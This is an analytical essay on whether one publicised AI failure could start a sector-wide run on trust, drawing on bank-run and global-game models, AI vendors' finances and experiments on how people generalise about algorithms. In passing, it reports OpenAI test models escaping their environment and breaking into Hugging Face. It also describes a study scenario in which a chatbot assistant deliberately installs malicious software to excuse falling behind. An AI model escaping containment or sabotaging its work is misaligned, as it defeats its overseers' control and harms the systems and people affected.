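# Could one publicised AI failure trigger a sector-wide run on trust?

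## What a run on trust in AI would be

In a run on trust in AI, users would abruptly stop using AI tools from several vendors, and their departures would cause others to leave. The name comes from the bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect other depositors to do the same. A vendor is a company that makes an AI model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of its customers are deployers, organisations that build the model into their own work or services. A user is any person or organisation that has to decide whether to keep using an AI tool.

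The trigger would be an incident, meaning a publicly known failure of an AI system or one that people blame on AI. People can blame AI for a failure in which it played only an indirect part. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, traced some recent outages to faulty software patches that technicians had rushed out to close security holes found by AI.

No such run has happened in AI so far, and people draw different forecasts from the same incident. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days dozens of AI companies had formed a coalition to build open-source security tools, so a large part of the industry responded to the failure of one kind of AI by promoting another. PYMNTS's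 *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) likewise treated the incident as a reason for banks to weigh open models against closed ones, which is a choice between suppliers. Four months later, some banks were warier. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described several of them restricting what their own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) may do, and one source spoke of a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. These reactions can be read as customers comparing suppliers, or as one vendor's failure making customers nervous about everyone's AI.

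### How a bank run works

The standard theory of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). A bank invests in long-term assets, which pay well only if it can hold on to them, while letting depositors withdraw on demand. This gives people who do not know when they will need cash better terms for an early withdrawal than they would get by holding the long-term asset themselves. It also means that the bank cannot pay everyone at once.

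Diamond (2007) illustrates the theory with a numerical example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which buys an asset worth 1 per unit if sold early and 2 if held. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 can wait. The bank offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 units to pay them, the remaining 68 grow to 136, and each of the 75 gets the promised 1.813. The 75 leave their money in because waiting pays more than withdrawing early.

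Each extra early withdrawal upsets this a little. It takes out 1.28 that would have grown to 2.56, and spares the bank a late payment of only 1.813. The people who wait bear the difference. Diamond's formula gives these payments:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Each of them gets | Each one who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
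| 70 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 1.28 until the money runs out | 0 |

The tipping point is 56.25% of depositors. A depositor who doesn't need cash but expects 57 people to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. If all 100 depositors try to withdraw, the first 78 in the queue get their 1.28, the next gets the last 0.16, and the other 21 get nothing.

So the same bank, with the same assets, has two possible outcomes. Only 25 people withdraw if everyone expects 25 withdrawals, but everyone withdraws if everyone expects a run. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs. The depositors are in a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. This game is dangerous because of complementarity: staying becomes less worthwhile as more others leave, which is why the numbers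 in the table's last column fall.

The good outcome gives way to the bad one only if depositors who expected 25 withdrawals come to expect more than 56. Diamond argues that a jump that large needs something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see too. A newspaper story can be enough, even a false one, because a depositor who knows it is false may still expect the others to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig's examples of triggers include a bad earnings report and a run at another bank. By the same reasoning, an incident at one AI vendor could drive away a second vendor's customers even if it gave them no information about the second vendor's product, but only if AI users are also in a coordination game.

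An article from the Cato Institute argues that the literature on panics, including Diamond and Dybvig's model, owes more to myths about American banking than to its history. Its main example is 1933, for which it favours the historian Wigmore's account. In that account, depositors ran on banks they thought sound because they expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar and wanted to get gold first. The model's logic still holds, but the objection shows that people can withdraw all at once for a reason that has little to do with fear that others will withdraw. The same could happen in AI, which makes a run there hard to identify.

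### What users can withdraw, and how fast

A run would show in what users do, and surveys of trust are a poor guide to that. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by the software company SAS, in which nearly 90% said that AI agents play some part in their organisation's decisions but only 66% said they trust such agents. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) similarly found that adoption was outpacing fear among consumers in 23 markets. Trust could therefore fall a long way without a run. A run would require users to stop their daily use or cancel subscriptions or contracts, employers or governments to withdraw permission to use a tool, or insurers to withdraw the cover without which a firm may not dare to use one.

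Consumers can move fastest. They can stop opening an app within the minute and cancel a monthly plan the same day.

Firms vary a great deal in how readily they withdraw AI after a failure. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) records that Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a dispute that cost it US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. Such retreats are common. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) cites a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had pulled back a customer-facing agent after launching it. Withdrawing an agent quickly may be harder. EY surveyed 1,754 executives and government officials for a study in December 2026, and fewer than half of the chief executives said their organisation could shut down an AI agent immediately if something went wrong, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's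 In Control?* (2026). Practically all the organisations using agents had been through an incident or a near miss in the past year and were still using them. That figure makes agents look somewhat better than they are, because firms that had already given up on them would not be counted. The banks that Reuters described are drawing up plans to keep operating if they have to switch an agent off. Such plans are prudent and would also make a later exit quicker.

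A company can withdraw its staff's permission to use an AI model faster than it can end a contract. In June 2026 JPMorganChase blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, Anthropic's model, two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). A block on one vendor in one territory could as easily have a legal or commercial cause as mark the start of a run on trust, and two similar decisions do not show that one led to the other.

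Public agencies can tell staff within a day to stop using a tool, but ending a contract usually means notice periods and a search for a replacement. Insurers are slower, because they mostly change their terms when a policy comes up for renewal, often once a year. But when an insurer adds an exclusion for AI, it can affect many firms that had no doubts of their own. Regulators have the widest reach and tend to act in steps. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which the regulator cannot see what a model can really do, reacts to incident reports and press coverage, and imposes increasingly strict measures with a pause between them. These are modelling assumptions, not findings, but they seem roughly realistic.

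### Telling a run from other kinds of retreat

Three tests separate a run from its neighbours: it is abrupt, it crosses vendors, and it feeds on itself.

How quickly trust must fall to count as a run is a matter of judgement. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* notes that online banking and fast communication can shorten a bank run, as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed in 2023. Few firms could remove AI from their operations that quickly, so a sensible limit for AI is probably weeks for most users and a few months for large deployers. A decline over several years would be serious for vendors, but it would not be a run. The rollbacks in the Digital Journal survey do not amount to a run either, unless they turn out to have happened close together.

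A boycott of one firm is not a run on trust in AI, because its customers go to a rival and overall use of AI hardly changes. A government ban could be sudden and sector-wide, but users would leave because they had been ordered to. It would become part of a run only if it also led people not covered by the ban to stop using AI.

The hardest thing to establish is whether some users are leaving because others have left. If a thousand firms read the same alarming report and each independently suspended its AI agents that evening, it would look like a run from outside. But a shared reaction to news stops once everyone the news persuaded has left, whereas a run continues among users the news did not persuade, who leave because others have. An investigator would have to find users who left for that reason. The restrictions that American banks placed on their agents do not provide this evidence.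 Reuters' sources attributed them to the incident and did not mention pressure from what other banks were doing, and the banks were restricting their agents rather than abandoning them.

### Where the comparison with a bank is weakest

Bank depositors hurry to withdraw because those who arrive late may get nothing. An AI user who leaves late may lose very little, because customers who leave early don't drain a shared pool of money. The tool will normally keep working however many others leave, and at worst the user has paid for an unused month. Departures might even help those who stay longer, since they free computing capacity on a crowded service.

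If AI users are in a coordination game, something other than a queue for cash must give each user more reason to leave when others do. One possibility is reputation. *RealHarm (2025)*, a review of recorded failures of language-model applications, found that damage to reputation was the most common harm to deployers. A firm whose AI fails can plead normal practice if all its competitors use AI too, but not if they have stopped. A vendor that loses much of its revenue may also cut support or drop products, which would hurt the customers who stayed. Both effects are plausible, but they are slower and less certain than the effect of a bank running out of cash.

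Vendors also lack the banks' defence of limiting withdrawals. In Diamond's example, the bank can announce that it will pay only the first 25 depositors who ask to withdraw. The other 75 then know that their later payment of 1.813 each is safe, so the run never starts. A vendor can make a customer pay the contract price, but it cannot make the customer use the product.

### Three positions

On the coordination view, a sector-wide run is possible because continuing to use AI is worth less when others stop. Once the benefit falls below some threshold, even users who are content with their own tools have reason to stop too.

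The spillover view does not depend on such a game. It holds that people treat AI as a single thing, so a failure at one laboratory becomes evidence against all AI, as Trent (2026) put it in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*.

On the switching view, users who are unhappy with one vendor move to another or carry on as before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?* draws a comparison with aviation, where nobody demands an end to flying after a crash, and argues that the greater danger is trusting technology too much.

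These views lead to different expectations on five points:

- What happened in other industries after one notorious accident. Customers who abandoned a whole industry would count against the switching view, and customers who went to a competitor would count for it.
- Observability, or how far users can see whether others are staying or leaving. The coordination view depends on it heavily. Someone who already judges all AI by one case does not need to see a crowd at the door.
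- Shared vendors, on whose models many deployers depend at once. Switching is harder than it looks if the rival product runs on the same model.
- Backstops, meaning promises made in advance to cover losses or keep a service running, as deposit insurance does for banks. They should calm a user who fears the departure of others, and do much less for one who has concluded that AI is unsafe.
- Concealment. Vendors that fear a run have a motive to hide incidents, but so do vendors that merely fear losing customers to a rival, so secrecy alone would not show which view the industry itself believes.

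## The case that a run could happen: staying depends on others staying

Whether an AI user has reason to leave when others do depends on how much that user loses from the others leaving. The stay-or-leave model compares this loss with the value of the tools and the burden of giving them up.

In a simple model, a large number of identical users each decide once whether to stay with AI tools or leave. A user who stays gets b minus c times the share of users who leave, where b is the benefit of the tools when everyone stays and c is the loss to a user who stays when everyone else leaves. A user who leaves gets minus s, where s is the loss from leaving, for example from retraining staff or returning to manual work. Users can't switch to a rival vendor in this model, so leaving means giving up AI.

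Staying pays better than leaving as long as the share who leave is below (b + s)/c. That gives three cases:

- If b is below minus s, a user should leave even if nobody else does.
- If b is above c minus s, a user should stay even if everybody else leaves.
- If b lies between minus s and c minus s, a user should do whatever the others do. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and so is everyone leaving.

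With c = 8 and s = 1, the middle range runs from minus 1 to 7. Leaving always pays minus 1, and staying pays as follows:

| b | Staying pays, if nobody leaves | If half leave | If all leave | Leaving is better once this share leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 37.5% |

A run is possible in every row, even the first, where users are very happy with their tools. Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank has the same feature. If a run and no run are both possible at b = 6 and at b = 2, the model so far gives no reason to think that a bad incident is more dangerous than a mild one.

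### Why there is a single threshold

Economists resolved this problem by dropping the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that in games with two players and two options, rational players must settle on the risk-dominant outcome as the errors shrink towards zero. In a symmetric game like this one, that outcome is for both players to choose the option with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either.

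In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through a version in which many players decide whether to invest. Their example becomes the stay-or-leave model if investing stands for staying and their measure of how good conditions are equals (b + s)/c. They eliminate, round by round, the choices that no sensible user would make.

Suppose each user's estimate of b has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Anyone who estimates b at below minus 1 leaves, whatever the others do. Now take a user whose estimate is just above minus 1. About half of the others probably have estimates below minus 1 and will certainly leave, which takes at least 4 off the value of staying. So this user leaves too, and the same reasoning then reaches users with slightly higher estimates. It also works from the top down. A user who estimates b at just under 7 expects at least half of the others to stay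 for certain, so staying is safe. Solving Morris and Shin's equation with these numbers gives the following boundaries:

| Round of reasoning | Users leave if they estimate b below | Users stay if they estimate b above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The two columns close in on 3, and the range in which both outcomes were possible disappears.

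A quicker way to find the same threshold is to consider a user whose estimate falls exactly on it. Everyone with a lower estimate will leave, but this user cannot tell how their own estimate ranks among other people's. Morris and Shin prove that, to this user, every share of leavers from none to all is then equally likely, provided that users know little about b beforehand or that the errors in their estimates are small enough to make prior beliefs unimportant. The user therefore expects half to leave on average, which makes staying worth b minus c/2. The user is indifferent when that equals minus s, so the run threshold is b = c/2 minus s. With c = 8 and s = 1, it is 3.

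Real users don't reason through six rounds, and Morris and Shin don't think they need to. A user who estimates b, treats every share of leavers as equally likely and picks the better option will make the same choice as a perfectly rational one. This seems a fair description of how a manager would decide with no idea what other firms will do.

Suppose b is 6 and an incident lowers it to 4. This is above the threshold, so there is no run. With errors of the size assumed above, about 8% of users leave because they underestimate b. If the incident had lowered b to 2, about 92% would have left. Those who leave get minus 1, although everyone would have had 2 if all had stayed. In the model, a single incident can therefore cause a run among users who still find their tools worth having. The size of an incident is also a poor guide to its effect, because a fall from 6 to 4 causes few users to leave,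 while a second fall of the same size causes a run.

Users as a group do best by staying whenever b is above minus 1, so a run when b is between minus 1 and 3 leaves them worse off. Morris and Shin note that players may avoid such losses if they can talk first. In a two-player version, honest talk can lead both players to the best outcome, provided that neither gains from persuading the other to stay while planning to leave. AI users might not meet that condition, because a firm that plans to pause its use of AI and return later would want everyone else to keep the vendor in business meanwhile.

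The threshold also depends on two simplifications that matter for AI. In the model, users form their estimates privately, but a publicised incident reaches everyone at once, which can move the threshold. The model also gives users only two options, while real users can restrict a tool without giving it up. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that with many players and many options there is still only one outcome as the errors in players' estimates vanish, but which one may depend on the pattern of those errors. The exact formula, c/2 minus s, is therefore best treated as specific to the simple model. The broader result, that a larger c makes a run easier and a larger s makes it harder, seems more likely to hold outside it.

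### How large c would have to be

Under this threshold, a run happens at a given b only if c is more than twice the sum of b and s. With s = 1, c must exceed 6 when b = 2 and 14 when b = 6.

This condition is demanding because being among the last users has to be worse than having no tool at all. If mass departures made a tool completely useless to those who stayed, c would equal b. Staying to the end would then have a payoff of 0, which is still better than the −1 from leaving. A decline in the product therefore cannot cause a run in this model by itself.

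That could happen in two ways. First, leaving late could cost far more than leaving early, for example if a vendor shuts down at short notice and its customers have to rebuild their systems in a hurry. In the example with b = 2, a late exit would have to cost more than 4, against 1 for an early one. Second, firms could face a harm that leaving later does not undo, such as liability for decisions they have already made with AI. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns the vendors' finances, so it bears mainly on the risk of a costly late exit.

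### Could departures bring down a vendor?

A vendor with large fixed bills and customers who can leave at will is in a position somewhat like a bank's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports such a mismatch in the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock market flotation. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. With leases on chips, the total could reach $750 billion. But about 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

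Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for lower prices. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so the contracted revenue equals roughly two months' sales at that rate.

In the model, longer contracts make a run harder to start because they raise s and lower c. They raise s because a customer who leaves must still pay the minimum, and they lower c because the vendor keeps some revenue when customers stop using the product. Raising s from 1 to 3 would lower the threshold from 3 to 1, so the incident that lowered b to 2 would no longer cause a run. However, Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises businesses to resist long-term contracts so that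 they don't become tied to one vendor. This is sensible for any one customer, but if most customers follow it, a run becomes easier.

OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Insiders blamed the stall in revenue on a disappointing model and customers not spending more, so this was not a run, and no incident caused it. Still, if flat revenue can make fundraising hard,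 a sharp fall would presumably make it much harder.

The figures for Anthropic suggest that even a large loss of customers would take a long time to affect the customers who stayed. Mowshowitz found that the company had $131 billion on hand before its flotation, which raised another $81 billion. Third-quarter revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11% imply costs of about $15 billion a quarter, so the original $131 billion alone would cover about two years with no revenue. That period would be shorter if the computing commitments fall due faster than Anthropic can renegotiate them. Serving customers is also a small part of its spending. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, against $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used to research and develop future models. A vendor in difficulty could cut the research and development spending first, so existing customers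 would lose the next model before they lost the one they had. Safety work might suffer sooner, since customers would find it hard to tell that a vendor was testing less.

Even a vendor's collapse would not necessarily make the run sector-wide. If departing customers weaken OpenAI, those who remain have a reason to leave, but they can move to Anthropic. For c to work across the sector, departures from one vendor must hurt the users of another. Investors are one possible link. When news of OpenAI's stall broke on December 4, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and many other companies that supply AI data centres fell too, according to 卓 and 陈 (2026), in *“钱”途未卜？*, a report in China's *Global Times*. A hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive also contributed to the fall. The same report cites a warning from the investor Steve Eisman that if either OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet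 its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole AI supply chain. Investors alarmed by one vendor's trouble could reduce funding for all vendors, but users would feel this only after months or years, which is slow for a run.

### Other reasons why staying alone might be costly

Software firms build integrations, the connections between an AI model and programs such as email or accounting systems, for products that many people use. If users left in large numbers, these firms would have less reason to maintain the connections, and fewer consultants would know how to repair them. The tool would then be worth less to the users who stayed, but as shown above, that can't produce a run unless it also makes leaving late much worse than leaving early.

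Legal exposure is a better candidate because it applies to every vendor's customers and could leave the last users worse off than if they had no tool. If their AI failed, they could no longer argue that using it was normal practice. But courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, so a firm loses only a partial defence when its competitors stop using AI. The effect could be large for hospitals and banks, and close to zero for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

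Tighter regulation after an exodus could affect all vendors too. Fewer users would be left to object to strict rules, and those who stayed would bear the costs of complying. But strict rules might also make AI safer and so raise b, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

There are plausible reasons to think c is positive, and the legal reason could in principle make it large for some users. But no one has measured c. A good test would be whether firms in regulated industries drop a tool more quickly once their competitors have dropped it, comparing firms that had the same information about the tool.

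### The objection that departures help those who stay

Computing capacity was so scarce in 2026 that an AI user may well have gained when other users left, which would make c negative.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter support this. According to Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, its revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity, about half of that quarter's spending of $9.9 billion. If customers left, a vendor in this position could buy less of its most expensive capacity, so its margins might improve even as it lost revenue. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said a vendor that runs short of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers or buy capacity that is scarcer and possibly more expensive.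 Customers who stayed would benefit if departures reduced the need for any of these measures.

Prices would probably fall as well. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already cut the prices of some models by December 2026 while competing with each other. Their huge computing commitments, which looked like a weakness above, would push prices down further, because a vendor that must pay for computers whether or not anyone uses them will want them used, even at a steep discount.

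If c is negative, each departure makes the next less likely, which is the opposite of a run. Let c be minus 4 and s be 1, and suppose an incident is so bad that b falls to minus 2. The tools are now worse than useless at the old level of crowding, and users begin to leave. Once a quarter of them have gone, staying is worth minus 2 plus 1, or minus 1, the same as leaving, so departures stop.

The objection is strong for the first departures and weaker for later ones, because shorter waiting times and lower prices are worth little to the customers of a vendor that is about to close. A more realistic model would let departures help at first and hurt later. Suppose the value of staying rises steadily from b to 2 more than b when half of the users have left, then falls steadily to 8 less than b for the last user. A user at the margin still treats every share of leavers as equally likely, but the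 average loss is now 1 instead of 4. With s at 1, the run threshold falls from 3 to 0, and an incident that lowers b to 2 no longer causes a run. Morris and Shin show that there is still such a threshold when departures help at first, as long as users switch from preferring to stay to preferring to leave only once as departures rise, and the errors in their estimates are well behaved. They do not rule out other, less regular outcomes in that case.

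This mixed version seems closest to the situation in 2026. A run that started over vendors' finances would have to continue through a long stretch in which each departure made the service cheaper and faster for the customers who stayed. That would do less to slow a run that started over legal exposure, since a cheaper and faster service does not protect a hospital in court.

### Formal models of trust in AI

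Three papers from 2026 model something close to a run on trust in AI. Nobody has fitted any of the models to an actual run, and they differ on whether one incident could matter much.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in the AI that governments use to make decisions. At each step, people's trust moves towards that of the people who influence them and back towards their own original opinion, and recent controversies lower it. Earlier controversies lead to further ones, and so does high trust, because a trusted system attracts more attention. Trust recovers from a shock if the system's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step, is below 1. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows.

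In the simulated cases, the factor by which a disturbance grew or shrank at each step was close to the sum of how strongly one controversy provokes the next and how much past controversy carries over. With values of 0.4 and 0.5, the sum is 0.9, so about a third of a disturbance remains after ten steps. Raising the first value to about 0.5 brings the sum to about 1 and makes the system unstable. Stability does not depend on the level of trust, so even a highly trusted system can be fragile.

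In Lai and colleagues' model, no single incident, however large, can make a stable system unstable, because an incident does not change how strongly controversies feed each other. If the system is already unstable, a small incident is enough to set off escalating controversies. In the stay-or-leave model, by contrast, one incident can push users across the threshold. The models differ because Lai and colleagues use linear equations, which leave out tipping points. They list this as a limitation, along with not having calibrated the model to data. The people in their model also don't decide whether to stay or leave. Still, the model suggests that the conditions before an incident may matter more to whether a run happens than the incident itself.

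Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, do give users a choice. Users deal repeatedly with developers, who can make safe AI at an extra cost or unsafe AI at the risk of a penalty. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or check what the developer did and respond to it, and checking costs something. Trust here means checking less often. Users and developers copy whichever strategies have paid off for others like them, and Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can persist:

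- Nobody adopts AI, and developers make it unsafe. This lasts if unsafe AI does its users net harm.
- Everybody adopts AI although it is unsafe. This lasts if unsafe AI is still of some use and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts AI and it is safe. This lasts if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety.

One simulation by Bashir and colleagues produces something that looks like a run. When the penalty is weak and checking is hard, most users at first adopt AI without checking it. Developers take advantage and stop making it safe, and adoption collapses. When checking is easy, the same simulation ends with developers making safe AI. The collapse is not a run in the sense used here, because a user's payoff does not depend directly on how many others remain. Other users matter only through the pressure that those who check put on developers. This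 suggests one way that staying could depend on others staying. If the most careful customers leave first after an incident, the vendor has less reason to keep its product safe for the rest. Bashir and colleagues do not study this, and their model treats all users as alike and leaves out hidden incidents.

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes the most direct case of users depending on each other. A doctor can reject an AI tool, use it for convenience, or reorganise work around it. Software that writes up consultations, for example, saves a doctor time straight away. But the clinic can see more patients only if its booking system and support staff also change, and that requires enough doctors to change their schedules. Below a tipping point, doctors drift towards using the tool only for convenience, above it they drift towards full use, and both outcomes are stable.

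Ercole's model is about adoption, so applying it to departures takes some care. It suggests that complementarity, the effect of colleagues' choices on one's own, is large for tools that reorganise a whole workplace and vanishes for tools that one person can use alone, which probably describes most AI use today. But a manager usually decides for everyone whether to use a workplace-wide tool, so abandoning it would be one person's decision rather than a run.

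Two other features of the model count against a run. Once full use has spread far enough, it becomes less burdensome and stays that way, because people forget the old way of working. This would presumably make leaving harder too. And when full use breaks down, doctors still use the tool for convenience as long as it saves them time. The American banks that restricted their AI agents in 2026 without abandoning them behaved similarly. Ercole assumes that doctors imitate colleagues who are doing well, and leaves estimating the tipping point from data to later work.

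## The case that failures spread because people judge all AI by one

Many users can give up AI at the same time because they read the same news and draw the same lesson from it, even if none of them cares what the others do. In the stay-or-leave model, this is the case where c, the loss from others leaving, is zero, so a user leaves only if b, the benefit of the tools, falls below minus s. An incident at one vendor can still drive away another vendor's customers by lowering their estimate of b. Such a spillover, a change in trust in or demand for one vendor caused by another vendor's incident, can be reasonable.

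### What one incident implies about other vendors

If there is a 20% chance that all AI models share a serious defect, and each vendor has a 30% chance of an incident in a given year with the defect and a 5% chance without it, a customer of vendor B should estimate a 10% chance of an incident at B that year (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%).

Now vendor A has an incident. Beforehand, the chance of a common defect together with an incident at A was 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, and the chance of an incident at A without a common defect was 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. The incident therefore raises the chance of a common defect from 20% to 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. The expected rate at B doubles from 10% to 20% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%), although nobody has learned anything about B's own product.

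Further news moves the figures again:

| What users know | Chance of a common defect | Expected yearly incident rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10% |
| A had an incident | 60% | 20% |
| A had an incident, and so did C | 90% | 27.5% |
| A had an incident, from a defect that only A's model has | 0% | 5% |
| A had an incident, and six other vendors had a quiet year | 19% | 10% |

If investigators rule out a common defect and show that the problem was specific to A, B's rate falls to 5%. This is lower than before the incident because the evidence also removes a worry that users already had. If investigators show only that a blunder peculiar to A caused this incident, other models may still share some defect. B's rate should then return to about 10%, assuming that such blunders are equally likely whether or not the models share a defect.

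In the last row of the table, six quiet years at other vendors almost exactly offset one incident, but quiet years don't make the news. A user who learns about AI from headlines will hear about A but not the other six, and will believe the chance of a common defect is 60% when the full evidence supports about 20%.

Suppose an incident does a user 20 units of harm, measured on the same scale as b. Raising the expected rate from 10% to 20% then lowers b by 2 for each of B's customers. Let s be 1, and let the customers' original values of b be spread evenly from −1 to 9. Everyone who started below 1 now falls below −1, so a fifth of B's customers leave at once, regardless of what anyone else does. If investigators then show that only A's model had the defect, each customer's b rises to 1 above its original level. The customers who left would gain by coming back, unless the burden of setting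 up the tool again outweighs the benefit.

This exit is sudden and crosses vendors, but it isn't a run on trust because it isn't self-reinforcing. It could start one, however. If identical users have b = 4 and the news from A lowers it to 2, they all stay when c is zero. When c is 8, as in the earlier examples, the run threshold is 3, so they leave. A spillover can therefore cause the fall in b that starts a run under the coordination view, even at a vendor that has had no incident.

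The 20% in this example is an assumption, but some suspicion of a common defect is sensible. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, a blog post, describes research on more than 350 AI models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The best models agreed most. However, this agreement doesn't show that models share a flaw that would cause a public incident.

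### What the experiments found

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that people generalise in this way, from 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, participants read a news story about mistakes in a government service. Half read a version that blamed an algorithm, and the other half read an otherwise identical version that blamed a person. One story retold a real case in which Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would get such calculations wrong.

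| Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Nationally representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Online workers told the usual error rate (Study 2) | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A d of 0.35 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a d of 0.55 the figure is about 65%.

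Knowing about AI did not seem to make people generalise less. The technology workers generalised about as much as everyone else, and in Study 2 participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms did not change the size of the effect. But in another study, Longoni and colleagues found a reliable effect only among participants who scored above 3.17 out of 5 on a scale of discomfort with new technology. This may limit the damage to vendors, since the people most inclined to generalise are perhaps also those who use AI least.

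Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalise because they see algorithms as all alike. In Study 2, they told all participants that between 35% and 40% of such calculations are wrong, so that different assumptions about the normal error rate could not explain the result. They also asked how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work were to one another, and algorithms scored 5.60 compared with 4.46 for people. In their analysis, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between the groups.

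Study 3 is better evidence for this explanation because it varied how alike the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states rely on different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 4.45 for a second person. If a general dislike of algorithms explained the effect, the effect should have persisted. In the Bayesian example, the same information would lower the chance of a common defect.

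A vendor could not count on the same result by insisting that its model is different. Participants in Study 3 were simply told that the algorithms would be hard to group together, and they had no reason to doubt it. A vendor saying this the day after a rival's incident would have an obvious interest in being believed. An independent evaluator would probably be more convincing.

Human oversight of the system being rated also removed the effect. Two groups read that an algorithm in Michigan had failed. One then rated an Ohio algorithm that made the final decision, giving it 5.39, and the other rated an Ohio algorithm that only assisted a person, giving it 4.30. A third group read that a person in Michigan had failed, and gave a person in Ohio 4.60. The study suggests that a deployer can protect itself from someone else's incident by keeping a person in charge, but it doesn't show that oversight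 at the failing vendor would have protected anyone else.

These studies had no control group that read about no failure. They show that people expect more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how far the news raised that expectation. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included such a group in a study of moral judgements. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing happened.

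Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to act immorally. The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and the rating of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. People in this experiment therefore generalised about human assistants too, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

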